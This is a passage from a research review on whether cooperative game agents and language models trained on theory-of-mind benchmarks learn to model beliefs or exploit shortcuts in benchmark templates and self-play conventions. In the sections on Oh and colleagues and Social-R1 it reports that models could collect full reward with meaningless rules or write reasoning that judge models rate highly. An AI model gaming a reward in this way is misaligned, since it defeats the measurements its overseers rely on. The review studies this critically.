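These agents coordinate almost perfectly with each other, and their training never rewards modelling a partner's beliefs. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, show how narrow this compatibility can be. They paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written conventions that human players use. They also tested programs written by language models. Each model had two hours to write a policy as code, test it in self-play and revise it, and the finished program played without the model's help.

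| Agent | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, given the conventions | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

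The Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Agents with almost perfect cross-play scores got only 4 or 5 points with it, while a program that had the bot's conventions in writing nearly matched the bot's own score. Success with this partner depends mostly on knowing its conventions, so these scores are weak evidence of whether an agent can work out what a partner believes when the conventions are unknown.

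In the last row of the table, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play while nudging it towards the program's moves. The programs alone scored lower than trained networks in self-play. Chirra and colleagues hypothesize that this is because it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long game, but they did not test this.

### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

In some cooperative games, agents can do well without looking at their partners. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for years the most popular test of cooperative learning, consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only the area around that soldier, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy army.

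Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained SMAC agents that knew only the current time step and which soldier they controlled. These agents did as well as agents with normal vision on several maps, did worse but still won often on others, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. SMAC's battles always start with the same soldiers in the same places, so a team can memorise one sequence of moves and replay it. The sequence may be hard to find, since it can involve tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, but agents can carry it out without observing their allies or enemies.

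Ellis and colleagues then examined agents with normal vision, which had learned to estimate how well a battle would go. A second network that received only the time step reproduced these estimates with an error of 5–10% for most of the battle, so even the sighted agents' estimates were largely predictable from how much time had passed.

SMACv2, the redesigned benchmark, picks the soldiers and their starting positions at random for each battle, so agents can no longer do well by knowing only how much time has passed. Ellis and colleagues also wanted agents to depend on each other's information. They call partial observability meaningful if one agent sees something that another needs for its decision but can neither see nor infer. This seldom happened in the original battles because soldiers could see so far. One variant of SMACv2 therefore guarantees a clear view of an enemy only to the first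 agent that spots it, and that agent has to alert the others through its behaviour.

### Agents that ignore what they see

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), found a similar shortcut in a game designed to reward predicting others. At every step of their Prediction Game, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' last actions, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are.

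Tessera and colleagues trained networks with and without memory, and blind versions that received no observations. They then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed fixed patterns.

| Team | Memory | No memory | Blind, memory | Blind, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two trained agents, two fixed partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

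The blind agents did almost as well as the others because agents that train together can settle into a predictable pattern of actions, so they don't need to watch each other. The sighted agents had learned to do this too, since their actions depended very little on what they saw or remembered. With unfamiliar partners, all four kinds of agent lost about half their score or more.

Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners. Each partner repeated an action several times before switching to the next, and began every game at a random point in its cycle, so no prior agreement could help. Networks with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the partners' actions. Networks without memory did worse, and blind networks failed to predict the partners. The agents' actions also depended much more on observations and memory than before. The algorithm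 and networks were unchanged, so the agents had been able to learn something better than the shortcut the original game allowed.

An agent can predict a partner that repeats a cycle by tracking the partner's position in it, much as the poker agents in earlier experiments tracked how often an opponent folded. The agents still did not learn to model beliefs, because a partner of this kind has none.

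### An audit of 37 cooperative scenarios

The same group then examined how common such shortcuts are. In an audit presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents on 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. They used two standard versions of PPO. In one, each agent learns from its own information alone, and in the other, agents also draw on shared information during training. They combined each version with networks that had memory and networks that had none, and repeated every combination with ten random seeds. (They left out the shared version in the original Overcooked, where every agent already sees everything.)

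The simplest test compared the scores of agents with and without memory. If an agent without memory scores just as well, the current observation is enough, and the task does not reward piecing together hidden information over time. Tessera and colleagues counted memory as helpful only if the gain in score was statistically significant across paired runs and the agents' actions depended on their memory.

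The other measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The most relevant is private information flow, which estimates how much agent $i$'s information helps to predict agent $j$'s action beyond what agent $j$ itself has seen and done:

$$\text{PIF}_{i\to j}=H(A_j\mid X_j)-H(A_j\mid X_i,X_j).$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are everything each agent has seen and done so far, including what it sees now, and $A_j$ is agent $j$'s next action. $H$ is the uncertainty about that action given the information after the bar. If agent $j$'s own information leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next action, as much as a coin toss, and adding agent $i$'s information reduces this to 0.8 bits, the flow is 0.2 bits.

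Two further measures describe how agents coordinate. Synchronous coupling measures how much agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other beyond what their current observations explain, as when agents have settled into fixed roles. Temporal influence measures how much one agent's past helps predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are often above zero even when the variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each game, which preserves how often each action occurs but breaks the actions' links to everything else. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average for the shuffled data.

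| Benchmark | Memory improves scores | Private information flow | Synchronous coupling | Temporal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (a faster SMAC), original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robots with jointly controlled limbs) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
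| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All scenarios | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved scores in only 16, so much of what the agents remembered apparently did not help them. Two thirds of the SMACv2-style maps had private information flow, the same share as in the earlier set.

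In Hanabi, memory added only 0.279 points, which was not significant. Memory may still be useful in the game, because the training methods may have failed to take advantage of it. The comparison also covers only agents playing with their training partners. Forkel and colleagues found that agents without memory needed a much larger entropy bonus before agents from separate training runs became compatible, and suggest that agents without memory depend on very specialised conventions. Two Hanabi agents with similar scores can therefore rely on quite different kinds of convention.

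### Overcooked and its redesign

In Overcooked, players prepare and deliver food in a shared kitchen. Every agent in the original benchmark sees the whole kitchen, while Overcooked V2 hides some information from some players. V2 has 11 layouts: the five original kitchens and six new ones. The audit detected private information flow in 20% of the original layouts and 82% of the V2 layouts, as the designers had intended.

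Yet memory did not significantly improve scores in any layout of either version, not even in the V2 kitchens where strangers have to establish a convention during the game. Results that Chirra and colleagues collected suggest this is because agents that train together can settle on a convention in advance and have nothing left to establish during play. In one of these kitchens, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 145 points with their own partners but −81 with strangers, because penalties exceeded the points they earned. Other-Play averaged −3 with strangers in the same kitchen, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172.

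### What the audit's measures leave open

Tessera and colleagues stress that their measures describe what particular learning algorithms did, not what a game requires, so a stronger algorithm could produce different results in the same scenario. The measures also show only statistical dependence, which doesn't prove that one agent's information caused another's action.

The audit's test for whether a property is present is lenient. Pure noise would exceed the average for shuffled data about half the time, and a property counted as present if just one agent passed under any of the training methods. The scenarios where the audit found nothing are therefore stronger evidence than those where it found something.

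A deeper problem with private information flow is that its exact value is zero for any agents that act separately. Agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history and current observation, plus chance, so once that history and observation are fully known, nothing that agent $i$ has seen can improve the prediction. The audit obtains positive values because it uses limited samples and replaces the full history with a short window or the network's memory state. Shuffling does not correct for this, since it also breaks the link between agent $j$'s actions and its own history. The difference between the two Overcooked versions probably reflects their design, but it is weaker evidence that agents used each other's private information than the percentages make it appear.

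Even a perfect measure of temporal influence would not detect belief modelling. In one MPE scenario, a speaker sees the goal and a listener has to reach it. Memory improved scores there, and the speaker had the strongest temporal influence that Tessera and colleagues measured in the three MPE tasks. But the listener can succeed by following a behaviour rule that links each message to a destination. It never has to consider what the speaker believes, and the speaker is never wrong about the goal.

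## Does rewarding correct answers about beliefs teach belief reasoning?

Games reward belief modelling only through the moves it leads to. A more direct approach is to give a language model a short story, ask about a character's belief, such as "Where does Anna think Ben will look for the apple?", and reward the right answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check each answer. The same approach has worked well for mathematics and programming.

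The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. In GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, it writes several responses to each question, with the group's average reward as the baseline. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct responses are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. As in games, the update doesn't depend on why a response succeeded, so every word of a correct response becomes more likely, even if the reasoning was faulty.

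### Better at harder questions

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether a skill learned this way carries over to other questions. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each of the seven possible combinations of three datasets, using 900 training examples from each dataset included. Hi-ToM contains template-generated stories in which characters move an object and leave the room. FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM contains stories designed to be hard for language models.

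The models improved greatly on the datasets they had trained on. Training on FANToM alone raised accuracy on its two-choice questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which none had trained on, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, against 59.2% for the untrained model. The gain from training on FANToM did not even carry over to a new question format. When asked to list everyone in a conversation who knew a fact or could answer a question, the FANToM model scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

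Hi-ToM's questions range from first-order ("Where does Anna think the apple is?") to fourth-order, which ask what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. Sarangi and Salam trained more models on questions of particular orders.

| Training questions | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
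| First-order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen in training. A model that worked through the nested beliefs should do worst on these, because each extra layer is another chance to make a mistake. If it got each layer right 90% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 90% on first-order questions to 66% on fourth-order ones. A rule that skips the layers would not build up errors in this way. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had exploited regularities in the template, but do not say which ones.

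### What the template gives away

In the *HI-TOM* stories (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), five characters enter a room and leave one at a time, and each may move the object before leaving. Some stories have two or three such rounds, and half include messages between characters. A first-order question names one of the five characters at random, a second-order question names two, and so on.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a story of this kind. A tomato is in a red envelope when Ella leaves. Mila moves it to a bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a bucket and leaves, and William puts it back in the envelope. A private message follows, but it does not affect the answer. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer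 is the envelope, because Ella left first and the others saw her go.

In a single round without messages, the correct answer is always the object's last location before any of the named characters left. The first of them to leave knows nothing of later moves, so those moves cannot affect a chain of beliefs that includes that character.

A cruder rule ignores the question and always answers with the place where the object was when the first character in the story left. This is right whenever the question includes that character, which happens 80% of the time for fourth-order questions, since they name four of the five characters, but only 20% of the time for first-order questions. It is also right if nobody moved the object in the meantime. The third column below shows the rule's accuracy in one-round stories without messages, assuming that each character moves the object half the time and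 always to a new place.

| Order of question | Names the first character to leave | Accuracy of the crude rule | Model trained only on fourth-order questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 39% | 35.0% |
| Second | 40% | 61% | 52.5% |
| Third | 60% | 78% | 73.3% |
| Fourth | 80% | 90% | 85.8% |

The close match shows that a rule can produce the reversed difficulty curve without using anyone's beliefs. It doesn't prove that the model followed this rule, especially as the real test also included longer stories and messages. The model trained on first- to third-order questions scored higher than the crude rule at every order, so it had learned something more, perhaps an unreliable version of the rule about the first named character to leave.

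Zhong and colleagues describe a shortcut of giving the object's location when the outermost character (the one the question asks about first) left. It answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. The description cannot be quite right. In the tomato story, the outermost character is Gracie, and the tomato was in the bucket when she left. The outermost character is the first of the four named characters to leave in only a quarter of fourth-order questions, so the rule that scored 99% was probably closer to giving the object's location when the first named character left.

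### An audit of eight datasets

Zhong and colleagues found such rules with a simple audit:

1. Show a language model a small sample of questions with their answers, and ask it to suggest shortcuts.
2. Write each suggestion as a short program that involves no learning.
3. Run the program on a separate set of questions.
4. Flag the dataset if the program's accuracy is at least 20 percentage points above the baseline and the difference is statistically significant.

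The baseline is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A second check is whether correct answers correlate with surface features, such as the length of an option or the words it shares with the story.

The audit flagged Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. Naming the last container mentioned correctly answers 72% of the remaining questions, which brings overall accuracy to 87%. In some of FANToM's two-choice questions, one option contains the words "does not provide", and that option is always wrong.

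The case against ToMi is weaker. One of its supposed shortcuts is to name the object's final container whenever a question includes "really" or "now", as in "Where is the apple really?" This is the correct way to answer such questions, because they ask where the object is. The shortcut shows that part of ToMi does not test beliefs, but it does not show that a model can answer the rest without reasoning about beliefs.

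The 20-point threshold is also stricter for some datasets than for others. If all answers are equally common, a rule must be right 70% of the time to reach it when there are two options, but only 27% of the time when there are 15, as in Hi-ToM. The other four datasets, OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed the audit, though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets may contain undiscovered shortcuts.

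Training on a flagged dataset lowered accuracy on another. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on that dataset but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM. Supervised training, which adjusts a model to reproduce the right answers directly, gave almost the same results, with 95.8% on ExploreToM and 34.2% on Hi-ToM, so the drop did not depend on reinforcement learning. Sarangi and Salam found a similar drop on Hi-ToM, from 44.4% to 37.1%, after training a model on ExploreToM.

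### Is the problem the data or the training method?

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets that had passed. They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Dataset | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (stories) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
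| MMToM (video and text) | 45.0% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| MuMA-ToM (video and text) | 43.3% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by an average of about six points. On OpenToM, both methods scored 95.0% on first-order questions, but on second-order questions reinforcement learning scored 87.7% and supervised training 77.3%. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning scored only 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised training. However, the supervised models learned from answers alone, so we don't know how they would have done with worked examples of good reasoning.

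These results may explain why Sarangi and Salam's models failed on OpenToM. The audit flagged all three of their training datasets, so the models may have learned shortcuts that were useless on OpenToM. If the data was the problem, reinforcement learning on cleaner data should produce a skill that transfers.

Several of Zhong and colleagues' other tests support this explanation. A model trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions scored 74.3% on second-order ones, up from 45.7% before training. It still scored lower on them than on first-order questions, as a model that works through nested beliefs should. The group also made small edits to the stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike", to reverse the right answer. These edits lowered accuracy on OpenToM from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the one given supervised training.

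Reinforcement learning on OpenToM produced smaller gains on other datasets. It raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4%, compared with a gain of 43 points on OpenToM itself. Supervised training lowered ToMATO accuracy to 56.8%. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose by 9 points with reinforcement learning, but this gain is hard to interpret because a model can answer many of ExploreToM's questions without considering beliefs.

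Data quality therefore explains part of the failure, but clean data did not produce a broad skill either. A direct test would train one model on flagged data and another on clean data, then give both the same unfamiliar questions. Zhong and colleagues came close to this, but they tested their ExploreToM model on Hi-ToM and their OpenToM model on ToMATO and ExploreToM, so the results are not comparable.

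### Right answers without reasoning

Lu and colleagues tested whether these benchmarks require explicit reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a Hi-ToM-style generator, keeping fourth-order questions for testing. Even the smallest model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8% with reinforcement learning, and to 88.2% with supervised training on answers alone.

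In the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the written reasoning shrank as accuracy rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its score on Hi-ToM nearly doubled, from 40.7% to 79.2%. On the tomato story, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave the right answer, so its written reasoning did not produce that answer.

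The largest model kept writing detailed reasoning. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% if they removed the concluding sentence. They see this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach larger models to track beliefs in a structured way. But reading that Ella left while the tomato was in the envelope would help GPT-4o-mini even if the model that wrote this was only following a rule about who left first.

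Lu and colleagues found supervised training about as good as reinforcement learning, and often better, whereas Zhong and colleagues found it clearly worse. They attribute the disagreement to the data, because a model gains nothing by writing out its reasoning if a short rule gives the answer. Their own results support this, since supervised training also did slightly better than reinforcement learning when they trained on ExploreToM.

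### Larger and newer models

If small models rely on shortcuts because they lack the capacity for anything better, larger models should do so less. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with up to 14 billion parameters. On OpenToM, the largest scored 91.6% after reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning and 92.1% after supervised training, so the advantage that Zhong and colleagues found did not appear. But the study used only OpenToM's simplest location questions, which left little room for improvement.

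Oh and colleagues did better by having the model write a short if-then rule before answering. For example, if Noor thinks a pitcher holds oat milk, she will make a latte with it. Across five model sizes and four datasets, writing rules raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 74.2%. The reward depended only on whether the rule contained the word "if" and whether the final answer was right, so a model could get the full reward with a meaningless rule. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers to other datasets.

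The best evidence of transfer comes from *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 700 difficult questions that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts. It then tested them on eight benchmarks, six of which were unrelated to the training data. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The full version also rewarded reasoning that followed a set sequence of steps, drew on evidence in the story and stayed within a reasonable length.

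| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Reward for answers only | Reward for answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of eight benchmarks | 58.2% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, average of eight benchmarks | 58.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Hi-ToM | 56.2% | 52.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Hi-ToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the larger model improved on all six unrelated benchmarks. This is hard to explain if such rewards teach only shortcuts. For example, the model had not trained on Hi-ToM, so it could not have learned the patterns in that benchmark's template. The smaller model got worse on three of the six, including Hi-ToM.

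Even so, the larger model's reasoning was often poor when training rewarded only correct answers. It began comparing the answer options before examining the story, and in a manual check, its final answers were right more often than the steps leading to them. Rewarding the reasoning reduced both problems. But language models helped judge that reasoning, so a model could also learn to write what those models rate highly.

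The still larger 27-billion-parameter model in *ZenGen* (2026) also improved on several social-reasoning benchmarks. Its developers combined reinforcement learning with supervised training and learning from other models, so its scores do not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

Simple false-belief stories are now easy for leading models. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for GPT-5 on one such task. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2025, answered 87–88% of Lu and colleagues' test questions correctly. The same models scored about 60% or less on Wu and colleagues' own expert-written questions, while human experts scored close to 90%.

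Models trained to reason at length also take shortcuts. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better on Hi-ToM when the questions came without answer options. With options, the models tended to look for the best match instead of working out the answer. The accuracy of o3 on Hi-ToM also fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest.

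Results in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) point to another shortcut. On reworded ToMi stories, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting answered 99.5% of questions correctly when a character held a false belief, but only 28.5% when the character's belief was true. The model may have learned to expect a mistaken character in any story of this kind. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only false-belief stories.

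## How can a game be designed so that shortcuts stop paying?

A model can score well on a test with only false-belief stories by always predicting that the character is mistaken, and a learner can do well in a two-box game with few swaps by always taking the small food. Changing the mix of stories or rounds removes both shortcuts. But some shortcuts work with any mix, and to remove those a designer has to change what the players can see, what they want, whom they meet or what rewards they get.

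### Separating the cue from the belief

Raising the share of swapped rounds in the two-box game to a third means the small-food habit is no longer a local optimum, but the screen rule still earns as much reward as modelling the rival's beliefs. The screen rule fails only if the rival sometimes knows about a swap that happened behind a screen.

Suppose some of the screens are transparent, and the learner can tell which. The rival can see a swap behind a transparent screen and goes to the box that now holds the 2, so the learner should take the small food. If the game is split equally among ordinary rounds, swaps behind opaque screens and swaps behind transparent ones, the scores are as follows.

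| Learner's policy | No swap | Opaque screen | Transparent screen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Always large | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Large after any swap behind a screen | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work out what the rival believes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |

The screen rule now scores a third of a point less than belief modelling, but it still beats both fixed habits, so a learner may get stuck using it. The rival is mistaken after half of the screened swaps. In those rounds, a learner that treats all screens alike earns an average of 1 by taking the large food and 0.5 by taking the small. It therefore drifts towards the large food before it notices that some screens are transparent. The drift stops if only one in three screened swaps happens behind an opaque screen, because both foods then earn an average of 2/3. The payoffs therefore have to be balanced for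 each cue separately, as well as across the whole game.

The learner can also improve its rule by taking the large food only after a swap behind an opaque screen. This rule scores 1.33 again, so the designer has to add another way for the rival to find out, such as a helper who shows it the boxes. Each addition makes the list of cues longer, but a learner that models beliefs still only has to work out whether the rival knows about the swap. With enough variety, the belief model may become easier to learn than the list, though the arithmetic doesn't show how much variety that takes. Adding variety also makes each kind of round rarer, which slows learning.

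### Hiding the decisive fact

A stronger measure is to hide information the agent needs, so that the agent can get it only from another player's actions. The redesigned versions of StarCraft and Overcooked did this to some extent. The card game Yōkai depends on it much more heavily. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) turns that game into a test for trained agents.

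In the simplest version, two players have to group nine face-down cards by colour. On each turn a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns up a hint card or places one on a card in the grid. A hint may show several colours, and the rules don't require it to be truthful. Players see which cards their partner looks at but not the colours. If you know that a card is blue, and your partner looks at it and a second card and then moves one next to the other, the second card is probably blue too.

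The scoring rewards players for relying on such inferences and ending the game before they have seen every card for themselves. Each of the four hint cards is worth 5 points if it is still face down when the game ends, but only 1 if a player has placed it correctly. A team that wins without using any hints would score 20, while a team that places all four correctly and never ends the game early would score 4.

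Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested methods that had produced near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi, and Chirra and colleagues later added programs written by language models. All the agents in this table had a memory aid that kept showing them the colours they had already seen.

| Agent | With its training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Large entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
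| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 |

When self-play agents ended a game early, they won 92% of the time with their training partners but 50% with strangers, so they had learned to interpret their own partners' moves but not moves in general. Without the memory aid, Other-Play agents scored zero. The game was still playable, since five people who played 25 games without the aid averaged 5.7 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9 with strangers. Chirra and colleagues report that programs written for their three test games include code that predicts a partner's responses and detects when the partner breaks a convention.

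Hiding information makes a game harder to learn, but a game that rewards players for acting on incomplete knowledge also rewards guessing. Here, hiding information created a new gamble. In the three-player version, agents trained with a large entropy bonus ended the game at the first opportunity. They won only about 4% of the time, when the cards happened to be in groups already, but each win was worth 25 points, so they still averaged 0.9.

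### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, suspicious behaviour points to a werewolf, so villagers can do well by voting out whoever looks guilty. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) breaks this link by adding a third side, the Jester, who wins only if the other players vote it out, in which case everyone else loses. The other players are six villagers, a Doctor and two werewolves. Mittal left out the Seer, whose nightly checks would give the villagers evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour.

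A guilty-looking player may now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should remove, or the Jester, whom they should leave alone. The werewolves have an advantage because they know who their teammates are. They can tell that any other guilty-looking player is either an unlucky member of the village side or the Jester, and that voting that player out may lose them the game.

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B played 20 games each, with the same model in every seat. The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Although the instructions warned every other role that a suspicious player might be the Jester, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60–70% of games. In a control experiment, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without a Jester but only 35% of games with one.

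Players who follow a fixed cue are easily fooled by anyone who learns to fake it. In half of the games, the Jester could read notes on what had worked before. DeepSeek's notes were the most sophisticated. One strategy in them was to vote against someone other than the main suspect to look like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect was gone, because doing so earlier might look like loyalty to the village. In a larger set of games in which Mittal shuffled the roles, such notes raised GPT-4.1's win rate as the Jester from 62.5% to 93.3%, while the villagers' rate fell from 28.1% to 3.3%.

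Mittal goes too far in reading the villagers' collapse as a direct measure of failed theory of mind. A third side wins some games however well the others reason. And when DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, no better than chance. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the Jester from a werewolf, a villager can't do so by reasoning harder. The werewolves' votes are better evidence, since the werewolves could have ruled out that the Jester was one of them.

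Adding the Jester defeats the rule "vote for whoever looks guilty". This doesn't show that training with a Jester would produce belief modelling, because Mittal's models learned only through written notes. The Jester also has a different goal from the other players, so recognising it requires inferring that goal. A trained werewolf could avoid the worst mistake with a new rule against voting for suspicious players outside its own team.

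### Leagues of opponents

A habit pays only as long as the other players allow it. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that DeepMind presented in 2019, is the best-known attempt to exploit this fact. To keep its agents from going in circles, as they can in ordinary self-play, DeepMind trained a league with three kinds of members:

- Main agents, which had to do well against everyone, played themselves and earlier members of the league.
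- Main exploiters had to beat only the current main agents, so they searched for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters searched for strategies that would beat the league as a whole.

AlphaStar's main agents played difficult opponents more often. One way to arrange this is to pick each opponent with probability proportional to $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is the agent's win rate against it. If an agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three old opponents, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the hardest opponent 71% of the time and the easiest about 1%. After 44 days of training, the final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

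A league penalizes any weakness that an exploiter can find, so it works well against habits that succeed only against an agent's own copies. But exploiters need as much computing power as ordinary agents, even though they aren't the final product. A league also doesn't force an agent to model beliefs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can defend itself just by being hard to predict, as the Stratego agents did. The Generals.io agent became superhuman without any exploiters.

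### Partners an agent has never met

In cooperative games everyone shares the reward, so instead of using an exploiter, the designer can train the agent with many different partners. No private code then works with all of them. The frozen crewmate in Among Us was a small version of this idea. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, applies it more systematically. The designer first trains a pool of self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. The final agent then trains with these copies, which no longer learn. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners, and copies from different starting points stand in for partners with different conventions. In the original Overcooked, agents trained this way without any human data worked better with people than self-play agents did.

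Fictitious Co-Play did much less well in Overcooked V2. In the four V2 kitchens where partners have to communicate or establish a convention, agents trained with it averaged between 6 and 46 points with strangers, according to results that Chirra and colleagues collected. Ordinary self-play averaged less than zero in all four, so training with varied partners did help. But Fictitious Co-Play agents scored far less than self-play agents did with their own training partners, and language-model programs scored between 120 and 218 points with strangers there. In the other two kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play did worse with strangers than self-play did.

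An agent can overfit to a fixed pool, learning the particular partners in it rather than how to deal with partners in general. In a pool of ten Hanabi players who use the same code but with different colours, an agent with memory can work out from the first few hints which partner it has, then switch to a memorised reply. There are 120 ways to assign the five colours, so a new partner who picks one at random has only a 1 in 12 chance of matching somebody in the pool. Enlarging the pool to all 120 would solve that problem, but every partner would still use the same kind of code.

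Successors to Fictitious Co-Play try to make the pool of training partners more varied. Maximum Entropy Population-based training rewards members of the pool for behaving differently from each other, and GAMMA trains a model that generates new partners. Chirra and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how to build a pool that covers the partners an agent will actually meet. Even a varied set of unfamiliar partners may not resemble those partners.

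Melting Pot, a collection of tests that DeepMind released in 2021, therefore keeps test partners separate from training partners. Researchers may train their agents however they like in its small game worlds, which range from cooperative to competitive. The agents then play alongside a "background population" they have never met. In some tests the new agents are the majority and play with a few visitors, and in others they are the visitors. A large gap between scores with training partners and with background players reveals private conventions and overfitting. A small gap is weaker evidence, because the background players may share habits with the training pool and may have no beliefs worth modelling.

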